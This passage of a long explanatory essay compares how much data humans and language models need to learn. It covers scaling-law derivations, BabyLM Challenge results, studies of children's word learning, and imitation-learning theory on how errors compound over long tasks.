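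The numbers from this experiment don't support the claim in Gwern's essay, which lists the experiment among the evidence that networks learn about as efficiently as people when the comparison is fair. On a smaller game, people needed about 3,000 key presses and a reinforcement learning program needed about 4 million actions, roughly 1,300 times as many. When that game was disguised, people needed 6,500 key presses and the program needed about the same number of actions as before, so the ratio was still about 600. Removing every object cue from the larger game slowed people elevenfold. If removing the cues had slowed people as much on the smaller game, the program would still have needed more than 100 times as many actions as they did.

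People playing the hardest version still had the advantage of knowing that things fall down, that the left arrow means left and that games have goals. The program was designed in 2018, so the experiment can't show how a pre-trained system would do. But it gives a rough idea of how much priors can explain. In this game, visual priors explain about a factor of ten.

### How much data would a bigger model save?

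Larger models learn more from each token. According to Patel, the brain has about 100 trillion synapses (connections between neurons) and the leading models have about 5 trillion weights, so perhaps models use data less efficiently only because they are smaller than the brain. We can check this with a standard formula.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted their losses with what researchers now call the Chinchilla law, after the model that came out of the study:

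$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The term with $N$ is the extra loss from having a limited number of weights, and the term with $D$ is the extra loss from limited training.

Training takes about $6ND$ calculations. With a fixed computing budget, a developer who makes the model 1% larger has to use about 1% less data. The larger model cuts the size term by $\alpha$ per cent, and the smaller amount of data raises the data term by $\beta$ per cent. At the best possible split, called compute-optimal, these two effects cancel:

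$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta\,\frac{B}{D^{\beta}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} = \left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Now give the model infinitely many weights. The size term disappears, so the data term can grow until it alone equals the old total. If $D'$ is the amount of data that gives the same loss as before,

$$\frac{B}{D'^{\beta}} = \left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)\frac{B}{D^{\beta}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{D}{D'} = \left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

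With the original constants, $\alpha = 0.3392$ and $\beta = 0.2849$, this comes to 8.5, so an infinitely large model would need about an eighth of the data. Patel rounds the saving to a factor of ten and concludes that model size can't explain a thousandfold or millionfold gap.

The original constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a published graph and found that the fitting procedure had stopped too early, which the original researchers confirmed. With the corrected values, $\alpha = 0.3478$ and $\beta = 0.3658$, the saving from an infinitely large model falls to a factor of 7.1. Going from 5 trillion weights to a brain-sized 100 trillion would cut the data needed by only about a factor of four.

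The saving is very sensitive to $\beta$, although Patel says different constants would not change the nature of the result. If both exponents were 0.1, the saving would be a factor of $2^{10}$, or about 1,000, but neither fit comes close to that.

The calculation also assumes a compute-optimal model, and many models are far from optimal. Companies often train small models on much more data than the law's optimum of about 20 tokens per weight, because small models are cheaper to run. A model with 7 billion weights trained on 14 trillion tokens has about 2,000 tokens per weight. For that model, the corrected formula gives a data saving of a factor of about 170. So some of the data in the headline ratio was used to reduce running costs, and a larger model could have done without it. But dividing 14 trillion tokens by 170 still leaves about 80 billion, roughly 400 times an adult's total.

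### Why the law may not describe brains

Hoffmann and colleagues' models had 70 million to 16 billion weights and trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. If a synapse counts as a weight, an adult has received about two millionths of a token per synapse. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five training runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per weight from their main fit because the formula described them badly. The models from these runs had losses up to 70% higher than others with similar computing budgets. Evidently, enlarging a model without giving it enough data doesn't work with the usual methods.

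Larger models can make better use of limited data if the training method changes. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) set no limit on computing but used only 200 million tokens of web text, the same as Patel's figure for an adult. Under the standard recipe, with the text repeated many times, a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million because it had begun to memorise. They then tuned the weight decay, a setting that discourages memorising by pulling weights towards zero, and found that the best value for the largest models was more than 30 times the usual one. With this change, bigger models kept getting better, and the exponent for size was 1.02, compared with Chinchilla's 0.34.

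The constants in the Chinchilla law therefore belong to a particular way of training. A brain isn't trained that way, so its constants could be quite different. But Kim and colleagues' curve also levels off. With infinitely many weights, it predicts a loss of 3.43, compared with about 3.27 for averaging the predictions of unlimited separately trained small models. Combining both methods gave a result that the standard recipe would have needed 5.17 times as much data to match.

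Other work finds savings of a similar size. *q0* (2026) describes a contest that allows 100 million tokens and unlimited computing. The contest's starting model already matches an ordinary model trained on a billion tokens. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, find that replacing data with computing brings diminishing returns as models and datasets grow. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) reports that a fixed pool of text limits both how large a model is worth training and how many times the text is worth repeating. These savings overlap with the saving from size, so multiplying them would overstate the total. A tenfold saving would still leave a language gap of at least 10,000-fold.

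Long extrapolations of the law are also unreliable. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, looked for alternative curves that fit four published sets of training runs at least as well as the standard one. At 300 times the largest training budget in each set, these curves' estimates of the computing needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also reports that the law's predictions get worse the further they are extended. The derivation is good evidence that making today's models larger, and changing nothing else, won't bring them near human data efficiency, but it is much weaker evidence that brains use a fundamentally different algorithm.

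Gwern proposes a middle position, that brains may be ordinary neural networks far too large for their data, trained in very large steps with strong protection against memorising. Such a network would learn few details but generalise well. Gwern considers this idea unlikely, though Kim and colleagues' results with heavy weight decay offer it some support.

### Is the gap real?

In June 2026, the person discussing driving with Byrnes argued on LessWrong that most of the gap comes from comparing learners that differ in prior learning, sensory experience and size. Size matters most for driving, because the model has to fit on the car's computer. The same writer thinks known ideas can close most of the remaining gap, such as letting the learner practise in a world model, replaying old experience and improving continual learning. Most of these use more computation to save data.

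The strongest evidence for this position is how efficiently pre-trained models adapt. They can often pick up a new notation from one example or use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading the instructions once. Low-compute methods for making pre-training itself more efficient provide weaker support. One of the author's examples was the practice on cellular automata, but Stern and colleagues later found that its benefits were mostly due to other settings. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) reports that, across languages and types of artificial data, the same set-up sometimes saved tokens in one run and wasted them in another.

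Byrnes thinks the idea that the brain is an enormous language model is coherent but wrong, partly because the brain's circuits look nothing like a transformer's layers. He doesn't think replay really reduces the amount of data a learner needs. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, played about 40 million games against itself. If a later version needed only 100 real games and imagined the rest, Byrnes would still consider the 40 million important, because a person replaying chess games in her head is mostly not paying attention to anything else, so her imagined practice takes up waking hours that have already been counted.

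Patel draws a similar conclusion from the scaling law and from how much it takes to teach trained models each further skill. He also notes that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations haven't been enough for robots to do complex, open-ended work. But human operators have used their own arms all their lives, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one about driving.

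Frank's study supports a real difference without relying on total word counts. It used parents' reports on the vocabulary of 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In its model, the odds that a child says a given word are proportional to her age raised to the power $\kappa$. If every hour of listening were equally useful, $\kappa$ would be 1, and getting 10% older would raise the odds by 10%. The estimates ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. At $\kappa = 11$, getting 10% older nearly triples the odds. For example, a toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can repeat "ibex" the day after a trip to the zoo.

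Frank then trained versions of GPT-2 on up to 24 million words of speech to children. Their $\kappa$ was about 1, so they showed no such acceleration. This comparison is fairer than most because the models learned from the kind of language that children hear, but it still isn't equal. Children's brains mature during these years, and the study can't separate the effect of maturation from that of learning how to learn. The children's vocabulary was measured by parents' reports of what they said, which depends on their ability to speak as well as the words they know. Small models trained from scratch may also lack the in-context learning that lets larger ones use a new word after seeing it once.

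Both sides think current systems lack something, so they agree more than their conclusions suggest. They disagree about whether the missing part is a set of known methods that nobody has yet combined at scale or something nobody has discovered.

### Which observations would decide it?

The most direct test would be to run Byrnes's thought experiment, in which a general learner gets a childhood's worth of experience and then 30 hours of driving practice. If a large enough learner built with known methods learned to drive, the LessWrong author would be right that nothing fundamental was missing. If a brain-sized learner still failed, Byrnes would have the better case, although critics could reasonably ask whether the artificial childhood left out something important, such as the child's own choices.

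A cheaper test would extend Kim and colleagues' experiment by keeping the 200 million tokens and going from about a billion weights to trillions, adjusting the weight decay at each size. The curve they fitted predicts that adding weights soon stops helping. If the benefit kept growing instead, model size could account for much more of the gap than the Chinchilla law allows.

Researchers could also measure how many examples a trained model needs to master a new skill, and repeat the test on models with more and more pre-training. If priors explain the gap, the number should fall towards what an educated adult needs. If it levels off well above that, better priors of the same kind won't be enough to close the gap. It is hard to find a skill that is new to a model trained on trillions of tokens. This is easier with models trained on only as much language as a child hears, because researchers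 can search all of the training data.

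## What do models learn from a child's worth of language?

Since 2023, researchers have trained dozens of language models on no more words than a child hears. Most of these models come from the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest in which entrants train models from random weights. They may use at most 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old has heard, or 10 million in a smaller division. The limit makes training efficiency easy to compare, because entrants can't make up for a poor method by collecting more text.

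### The rules and the tests

The organisers offer a ready-made set of 100 million words. It has 29 million words of conversation with young children, 26 million of children's stories, 20 million of film subtitles, and smaller amounts of simple Wikipedia articles and adult conversation. Entrants can also put together their own text within the limit.

In the first two years of the BabyLM Challenge, models could train on the same text any number of times, and more passes gave better scores. The limit is now ten passes. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) explains that dozens or hundreds of repetitions are unrealistic for a child and favour groups with more computing power. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) points out that reading a thousand-word article ten times gives ten thousand words of exposure, though it is still only one article.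 With ten passes through 100 million words, a model may process a billion words in total, whereas a child hears most sentences once.

The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Individual people score about 90%. COMPS uses similar pairs to test whether a model knows the properties of things and can extend them to unfamiliar things. For example, a model that reads that a "dax" is a kind of robin should expect a dax to have feathers. EWoK tests whether a model can tell plausible everyday situations from implausible ones. In the entity tracking test, a model reads about objects moving between numbered boxes and picks the correct contents of one box from five descriptions.

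For the GLUE tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, entrants first fine-tune the model on up to 10,000 labelled examples per task. The full list of evaluations in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) also includes two measures of human likeness. One compares how improbable each word is under the model with how long people take to read it. The other compares the order in which the model learns words with the order in which children learn them.

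### What won

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first contest attracted more than 30 entries. The winner, ELC-BERT, is a variant of BERT, a transformer that learns by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides. In ELC-BERT, each layer receives a mixture of the outputs of all earlier layers. After training on 10 million words, it scored 80% on BLiMP. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, was trained both to fill in hidden words and to predict the next token. It scored 81% with 10 million words and 86% with 100 million.

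In 2025 the organisers gave separate prizes for language tasks and human likeness. AMLM, which hides words it predicts poorly more often than words it predicts well, won the language prize for 10 million words with an average of 58.3 over the language tests. The winner for 100 million words, a model that fills in many hidden words over several steps, averaged 58.4. GPT-BERT, the previous year's method, reached 63.0 when the organisers retrained it as a baseline under the ten-pass limit, so no entrant with 100 million words improved on it.

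The limit also seems to have lowered grammar scores. One retrained version of GPT-BERT scored 72% on BLiMP with 10 million words, nine points below the 2024 winner. Some of the drop may be because the earlier model was trained on different text.

*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) announced a new track covering English, Dutch and Chinese for the fourth contest. Entrants' papers show no large gain in English grammar. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best BLiMP score on the leaderboard in early May was 80.75%, from a model trained on about 100 million words. In *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026), a model with 12 million weights scored 71.2% after training on 10 million words, almost the same as a GPT-BERT baseline more than twice its size. On everyday knowledge, *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports the leaderboard's highest EWoK score at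 the time of writing, 59.5%.

### Simple text first, and other disappointments

Children hear simple sentences before complicated ones, so many entrants have tried presenting text to models in the same order, sorting it by sentence length, variety of vocabulary and grammatical complexity. This approach, called curriculum learning, was again the most popular in 2025, but the best entries changed the model's design or training task instead. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) concludes that ordering text by hand gives no consistent improvement. Choosing what the model practises based on its own errors has worked better, as with AMLM.

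Training on text closer to what children hear hasn't made much difference either. Bazin and colleagues found that GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children scored the same on BLiMP as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text. Other comparisons have had mixed results.

Results with pictures and feedback have also been disappointing so far. The *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) introduced a set of images with text, but no entry that year beat the organisers' baselines for models that use both. In 2025 the only such entry did worse than the baselines. Charpentier and colleagues think the image data they supplied, which another network had already processed, may have held entrants back.

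The 2025 contest also allowed a larger model to act as a teacher. In the winning entry for that track, a small model wrote endings to stories, a version of Llama scored them for coherence, readability and creativity, and the small model learned from the scores by RL. It averaged 54.4 on the language tests, compared with 54.1 for the organisers' own teacher-based system and 63.0 for the best GPT-BERT baseline, which was trained only on text. This is some evidence that adding rewards to a child-sized amount of text isn't enough by itself. But a score for a story is a poor substitute for the experience Sutton has in mind, in which an action has consequences in the world.

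### Ten times as many words

Bazin and colleagues observe that models learn much of their grammar from the first 10 million words, as Zhang and colleagues reported in 2021. With ten times as much text, GPT-BERT's score rose from 81% to 86%, which removed only about a quarter of its errors. Some models trained on 100 million words or fewer did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion weights trained on trillions of tokens. The enormous difference in data between children and large models is therefore a poor guide to how much text a model needs to learn common grammatical patterns.

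Models have more trouble with rarer patterns. Turning "The boy who is tall is hungry" into a question means moving the second "is" and leaving the first in place. GPT-2 models trained on 10 million words were barely better than chance at forming such questions, and training on 50 million words didn't help. Bazin and colleagues cite evidence that children have adult-like grammar by the age of five, after about 50 million words. They conclude that experiments with these models haven't established whether a learner can acquire grammar from a child's input without inborn knowledge of language.

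Bazin and colleagues also found that models trained to fill in hidden words beat those trained to predict the next token. GPT-2, a next-token predictor, scored only 75% on BLiMP after training on 100 million words, probably in part because its design is old. Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, trained a much larger but otherwise fairly standard next-token predictor on the same amount of text, and it scored 79.7%.

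Their results also show that the effect of extra text differs between abilities. The table gives scores for two of their models, which predict the next token and apply the same layer many times. The model trained on 100 million words also has about 15 times as many weights as the other.

| Test | Guessing | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (BLiMP) | 50% | 72% | 81% |
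| Properties of things (COMPS) | 50% | 53% | 60% |
| Everyday knowledge (EWoK) | 50% | 52% | 55% |
| Contents of boxes (entity tracking) | 20% | 25% | 33% |
| Last word of a passage, in the model's top five (LAMBADA) | near 0% | 13% | 51% |

The 13% comes from a model of the same design trained on a different sample of 10 million words. LAMBADA uses passages whose last word is hard to guess from the final sentence alone, so the models had learned to use earlier sentences too. But their knowledge of the world was weak. In tests of ordinary transformers, adding weights soon stopped improving grammar but kept improving performance on COMPS, perhaps because a larger network has more room to store facts.

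None of these tests needs a long chain of reasoning. Entity tracking comes closest, since the model has to keep track of what is in each box after every move. AMLM, which did best on this test among the 2025 winners, chose correctly 44% of the time. Gülbahar and colleagues are cautious about the test because GPT-BERT did better on it when trained on 10 million words than on 100 million.

The organisers also considered using prompts instead of fine-tuning, but found that the models had seen too little text to learn reliably in context. Charpentier and colleagues note that the induction heads in Olsson and colleagues' study appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

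A 13-year-old who has heard 100 million words can usually solve simple equations and explain why a plan went wrong. Language models trained on the same number of words with current methods don't reason that well. We can't tell from the contest what the models lack, because the child also has inherited abilities, a body and years of experience that a transcript wouldn't include.

### What one child sees and hears

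A network can learn some links between words and objects from a small part of a single child's experience. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video covered about 1% of his waking life. The network learned to match video frames with what people were saying at the time. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures, it chose the right picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

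The network had no built-in rules about how words work, so the result weakens the claim that a child must be born with such rules to learn her first nouns. But most of the evidence concerns common objects in the same child's video, and the network did considerably worse on photographs of unfamiliar examples. Matching a word to a picture also requires much less than using it in a sentence.

Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, left out the pictures and compared families. They used transcripts of what children aged 6 to 36 months heard and said at home in 20 English-speaking families. The transcripts totaled 2.8 million tokens, with about 1,000 to 725,000 per family. The researchers trained separate models on each family's speech, on mixtures of families, and on all the transcripts together. They tested the models only on sentences whose words all appeared in the transcripts.

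On a grammar test with simple vocabulary, GPT-2 models trained on text from one family averaged 55%, and models trained on text from all 20 reached 67%. Mixing families made little difference when the total amount of text stayed the same. Scores for word meaning rose more slowly. The models trained on all 20 families got 50.5% on COMPS and 50.1% on EWoK, where guessing would get 50%, so they had learned almost nothing that those tests measure.

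These models had much less language to learn from than a real child does. In his later study of word learning, Frank estimates that a child hears an average of 561,000 words a month. At that rate, the average family's transcript covers about a week of speech, and all 20 together cover about five months. The results show that the models begin to learn grammar before they gain knowledge of the world, but they don't show what a model could learn from everything one child hears.

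Models trained on some families' speech also did better than the amount of speech alone would predict. The mixture of words and the way parents and children took turns both mattered, much as they do in studies of children. Children tended to learn words earlier if the models predicted those words more easily. A model can therefore help show which words are easy for children to learn, even if it learns them differently.

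### Why later words come faster

The contest compares models with children at the end of training. Frank looked at the course of learning and found that word learning speeds up in children but not in small language models.

His starting point is a common picture in which each word is a bucket and each hearing of it adds a drop. When the bucket is full, the child knows the word. Frank lets the drops grow with age. In his formula, the odds that a child says a word are

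$$\frac{p}{1-p} \;\propto\; e^{\xi-\delta}\left(\frac{t}{18}\right)^{\kappa}$$

where $p$ is the probability that she says it, $t$ is her age in months, $\xi$ is how efficiently she learns and $\delta$ is how hard the word is. If $\kappa$ is 1, every drop is the same size. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a child says "spoon" at 18 months. With $\kappa=1$, the chance rises to 13% by 24 months. With $\kappa=11$, near the low end of Frank's estimates for children, it rises to about 72%.

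The estimates come from five sets of records, with at least three vocabulary checklists for each child. Forcing $\kappa$ to be 1 made the model fit far worse in every set. For the English-speaking children, the constrained model implied that they would learn the words on the checklist at ages from 5 months to 21 years. Estimates for individual children are unreliable because most children had only a few checklists, but nearly all the estimates were above 1. Restricting the analysis to easier, harder or random selections of words barely changed the result.

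Frank measured how quickly each word became more predictable to GPT-2 as the amount of training text grew. The fitted curves had an exponent of about 1, both across 180 models trained on different amounts of text and during a single training run. The children's exponents were still far higher when he fitted their data the same way.

The models' overall loss followed the scaling law described earlier, with an exponent of about 0.32. Each tenfold increase in text therefore removed about half of the loss that training could still remove. The children's equivalent share grew with age.

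One explanation is that children learn how to learn. A toddler who knows "cup" and sees a cup beside a whisk can guess what "whisk" means the first time she hears it. Children also learn general patterns, such as that objects with the same name usually have similar shapes, and use grammar to work out what kind of thing a new word describes. If this is right, children's training efficiency improves because their adaptation efficiency improves. Frank notes that simulations by Mitchell and McMurray count against the simplest version of this idea. In the simulations, letting known words help with new ones changed when vocabulary grew, but didn't by itself make the growth accelerate.

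Maturation is another possible explanation. Memory and attention improve over the same years, and children get faster at recognising familiar words, which leaves them more time to make sense of the rest of a sentence.

The large exponent also depends on how the formula turns hearings into speech. Suppose every hearing counts equally and a child says a word once she has heard it $n$ times. If the hearings come at random, the chance that she has reached $n$ rises steeply around one age, and the exponent at the middle of the curve is roughly

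$$\kappa \approx 4\sqrt{\frac{n}{2\pi}}$$

For $n=50$ this is about 11, without any acceleration. Frank's stronger evidence is that children seem to need fewer hearings for words they learn later, which wouldn't happen if every word took the same number. But the checklists contain words that toddlers often know. A rare word that took hundreds of hearings would probably not be listed, so the real drop in hearings needed may be smaller than it looks.

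Larger language models can pick up a new word from their input, but only after training on far more text than a child hears. Frank also cites work by Wang and colleagues suggesting that models can learn words quickly if researchers train them specifically to learn from a few examples. The study shows that ordinary pre-training on child-sized data doesn't produce the acceleration in word learning, but a different kind of training might.

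### Getting more from the same text

Kim and colleagues' combination of repetition, very strong weight decay and averaged models, which matched ordinary training on about five times as much text, is one way to use extra computing in place of data. Gülbahar and colleagues change the network instead. In an ordinary transformer, each layer has its own weights, so a deeper network can also memorise more. A recursive transformer applies one layer again and again:

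$$h^{(r)} = F_\theta\big(h^{(r-1)}\big), \qquad r = 1, \dots, R$$

Here $h$ is the network's internal state and $F_\theta$ is the layer, which is shared across steps except for a few small settings. Raising $R$ increases the computation per token while adding almost no weights.

Trained on 10 million words, the recursive model averaged 45.8% on BLiMP, COMPS and LAMBADA, against 45.1% for the best ordinary transformer. With 100 million words, it averaged 63.9% against 63.5%, using a third as many weights. Repeating the layer more times helped only up to 16 steps in the 10-million-word setting. Ordinary models got worse when given the same amount of computing through extra passes over the text. The recursive design is a better use of computing when text is scarce, but its gains are tiny compared with the difference between models and children.

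A model can also write more text for its own training. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025), Yang, Zhang and colleagues found pairs of related documents in a training set and taught a model to write one from the other. They then used that model to produce many new documents. Training on these together with the originals gave a good part of the benefit of having 20 times as much original text. Those experiments used far more data than any child hears, so it is unclear how well a model trained on 10 million words could write useful training text for itself.

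Adding the right facts can help much more if the test is narrow. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports on a separate contest with a limit of 102 million Chinese words. The winning model's training text included 6.8 million words of generated material, much of it on how characters sound and how their parts fit together. The model scored 92% on tests of that knowledge, compared with 61% for Qwen3-0.6B, a small model trained on far more text. It could judge whether characters sounded alike even for pairs that weren't in the added material, but its knowledge of how characters break into parts depended much more on having seen the relevant facts.

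A more radical proposal would change what the model predicts. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (Korchinski, Favero and Wyart, 2026) studies an artificial language in which hidden symbols expand into groups of smaller symbols, level by level, until they become visible tokens. English sentences similarly contain phrases, which contain words. Each hidden symbol can expand in $m$ ways, and a learner has to discover which groups are interchangeable, as "the dog" and "my cat" often are.

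It can do so by noticing that interchangeable groups appear in similar surroundings. If the learner always predicts tokens, this evidence gets weaker for the higher levels, because every level in between adds another $m$ possible wordings. A learner that predicts its own internal representations can instead give each group a label once it has worked that group out, and then predict labels from neighbouring labels. The evidence stays equally strong at every level. With $v$ symbols per level and $L$ levels, the numbers of examples needed are roughly

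$$P_{\text{tokens}} \sim v\,m^{L+1}, \qquad P_{\text{representations}} \sim v\,m^{3}$$

For 16 symbols, eight expansions each and four levels, the two counts are about 524,000 and 8,200 examples. With six levels, the first grows to about 34 million and the second stays the same. Korchinski and colleagues prove the second result for a method that repeatedly groups similar items, under some assumptions about the artificial language. In experiments, data2vec, an existing way of training networks to predict their own representations, followed the same pattern. Transformers that filled in hidden tokens needed far more examples.

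This could explain much of why children need less data, since some theories hold that the brain also predicts its own activity. But the artificial language is much simpler than a real one. Its sentences all have the same structure, its rules are not recursive, and context never changes what a group means.

*Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* reports a small test on real language. One model, trained on 10 million words, learned to predict its own next internal state as well as tokens. It scored 1.9 points higher on BLiMP and 2.7 points higher on EWoK than a model that predicted only tokens. However, it also had about 10% more weights, and each result comes from a single training run, so the added prediction task may not account for the whole gain.

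## Does learning by imitation limit what a model can do?

Better methods may reduce the amount of text a model needs, but a model that predicts text still learns by imitation. Sutton told Patel that language models learn from "here's a situation, and here's what a person did", which suggests that they should do the same. Theorists have studied imitation learning for decades, often for robots and cars, and have proved that it can fail in several ways. How far these results apply to language models depends on what the proofs assume.

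### How small mistakes add up

Suppose a program learns to steer by copying recordings of a careful driver. The driver always keeps the car near the middle of the lane, so the recordings don't include views from near the edge. If the program lets the car drift towards the edge, it has to steer from a view that wasn't in its training data, so it is likely to make another mistake.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, start from an earlier proof by Ross and Bagnell about this problem. If a copier chooses wrongly with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations an expert gets into, it can make as many as $\epsilon T^2$ mistakes over $T$ steps. To see where the square comes from, suppose the copier goes wrong at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon$ and then gets every remaining step wrong too. The expected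 loss is at most about

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon\,(T-t+1) = \epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

Doubling the length of the task gives the copier twice as many chances to make a mistake, and it loses about twice as many steps each time it makes one. The table gives the exact figures for a 1% error rate and a 100-step task.

| What happens after a mistake | Expected mistakes |
|---|---|
| The copier carries on as well as before | 1 |
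| It stays wrong until another mistake happens to cancel the last one | 29 |
| It gets every later step wrong | 37 |
| It gets every later step wrong, and always goes wrong at step 1 | 100 |

The last row reaches the limit of $\epsilon T^2$. That copier would act correctly in 99% of the expert's situations, but it never encounters any of them.

LeCun makes a simpler version of the argument about language models. If each token has a probability $e$ of leaving the set of acceptable answers, the probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is acceptable is

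$$(1-e)^n$$

If each token independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that a 100-token answer contains no errors is about 37%, an example *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) uses to introduce the argument. For 1,000 tokens, the chance is 0.004%. LeCun was still making this argument in September 2025, when he told a seminar that autoregressive language models "are doomed", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

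The formula is correct if the error rate is the same for every token, errors are independent, and the model can never recover from an error (*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, 2026). LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview (Sawtell-Rickson, *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, 2025).

The assumption about recovery matters most. Suppose a model goes off track with probability $e$ at each step but, when off track, recovers with probability $r$. In the long run it is on track $r/(e+r)$ of the time. With $e = 0.01$ and $r = 0.1$, that is 91%, whether the answer has 1,000 steps or a million. Current models often produce correct solutions thousands of tokens long. Without recovery, a model would need an error rate of about 0.007% per token to get half its 10,000-token answers right.

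Some tokens also matter much more than others. *Beyond Exponential Decay* proposes separate error rates for a few key tokens and for the rest. If a 100-token answer has five key tokens with a 1% error rate, and the other tokens have a rate of 0.01%, the whole answer is right 94% of the time. For long answers, the distinction helps only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length. That may not be true of an argument in which every line depends on the one before, because each line may contain a key token.

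Models don't always recover from their mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models the plan and the knowledge for a long task, so they only had to carry it out. Models made more mistakes when their input already contained their own earlier ones, and larger models were no less prone to this. Letting the models reason in writing reduced the effect. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) argues that models have a limited ability to correct themselves without outside feedback, and suggests that stronger models make fewer shallow errors but more deep ones that are hard to fix.

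Sinha and colleagues also point out that small gains in accuracy compound, just as errors do. Even if errors are independent and can't be corrected, as LeCun assumes, cutting the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1% raises the length of task that a model completes half the time from 69 steps to 693. A small improvement per step can therefore make a model far more useful.

### When copying works at any length

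The $\epsilon T^2$ result starts from a given error rate per step. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, start from the number of demonstrations instead. They prove that a copier trained with the log loss, the same loss as in next-token prediction, need not do worse on longer tasks. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

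$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of complete demonstrations, $R$ is the largest possible total reward, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner chooses among. Suppose there are a million policies, 10,000 demonstrations, and a reward of 1 for a correct solution. Then, with 95% confidence, the copier's success rate is within 1.4 percentage points of the expert's. The length of the task doesn't appear in the formula.

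The proof considers whole demonstrations. The log losses at each step add up to the negative log probability of the entire demonstration, so training fits complete sequences as well as single steps. Until the copier first departs from the expert, it sees exactly what the expert would have seen. The chance that it ever departs is therefore the same whether it is measured along the copier's path or the expert's, so the proof does not have to account for the mismatch that caused the trouble with the car.

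The result needs several conditions:

- One of the policies the learner can represent must be exactly the expert's.
- The total reward must not grow with the length of the task. One mark for a finished proof meets this condition, but a point for every correct line does not.
- The number of possible policies must not grow with length. A transformer meets this condition because it uses the same weights at every position.
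- The expert must always do the same thing in the same situation.

If the expert's choices vary, as human writers' do, and the only reward comes at the end, the guarantee still doesn't depend on length, but it improves more slowly as demonstrations are added. Halving the shortfall can take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. If the expert varies and there is a reward at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the length. Foster and colleagues prove that no imitation method can avoid this in general.

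In tests of the prediction on a simulated walking task and an Atari game, models trained by imitation did no worse as the task got longer. Results for generating text were broadly similar but less clear-cut. The theorem is useful for explaining the effect of task length, but much less useful for estimating how much data a real model needs, because counting every setting of billions of weights as a separate policy would give an absurdly large number of demonstrations.

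No language model meets the condition of representing the expert exactly, because the "expert" is everyone who has written text on the internet. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) compares the trained model with the best model the network could have represented when this condition fails. For any training method that adds up a loss token by token, the ratio of the trained model's error to the best model's error grows, in the worst case, at least in proportion to the length of the text.

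The text contains enough information to avoid this growth, but the known method is impractical. For one simple class of models, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can avoid most of the growth, assuming that a standard problem in cryptography is hard. These results concern worst cases, so they don't show that ordinary text causes much trouble. They do suggest that the growth matters less for larger networks, which can represent the data better and so have smaller errors to multiply.

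### Letting the copier make its own mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner first imitates recordings of an expert. It then acts by itself, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the right action. The learner trains on the old and new examples, and the cycle repeats. A driving program that drifts to the edge of the road therefore gets examples of how to steer back.

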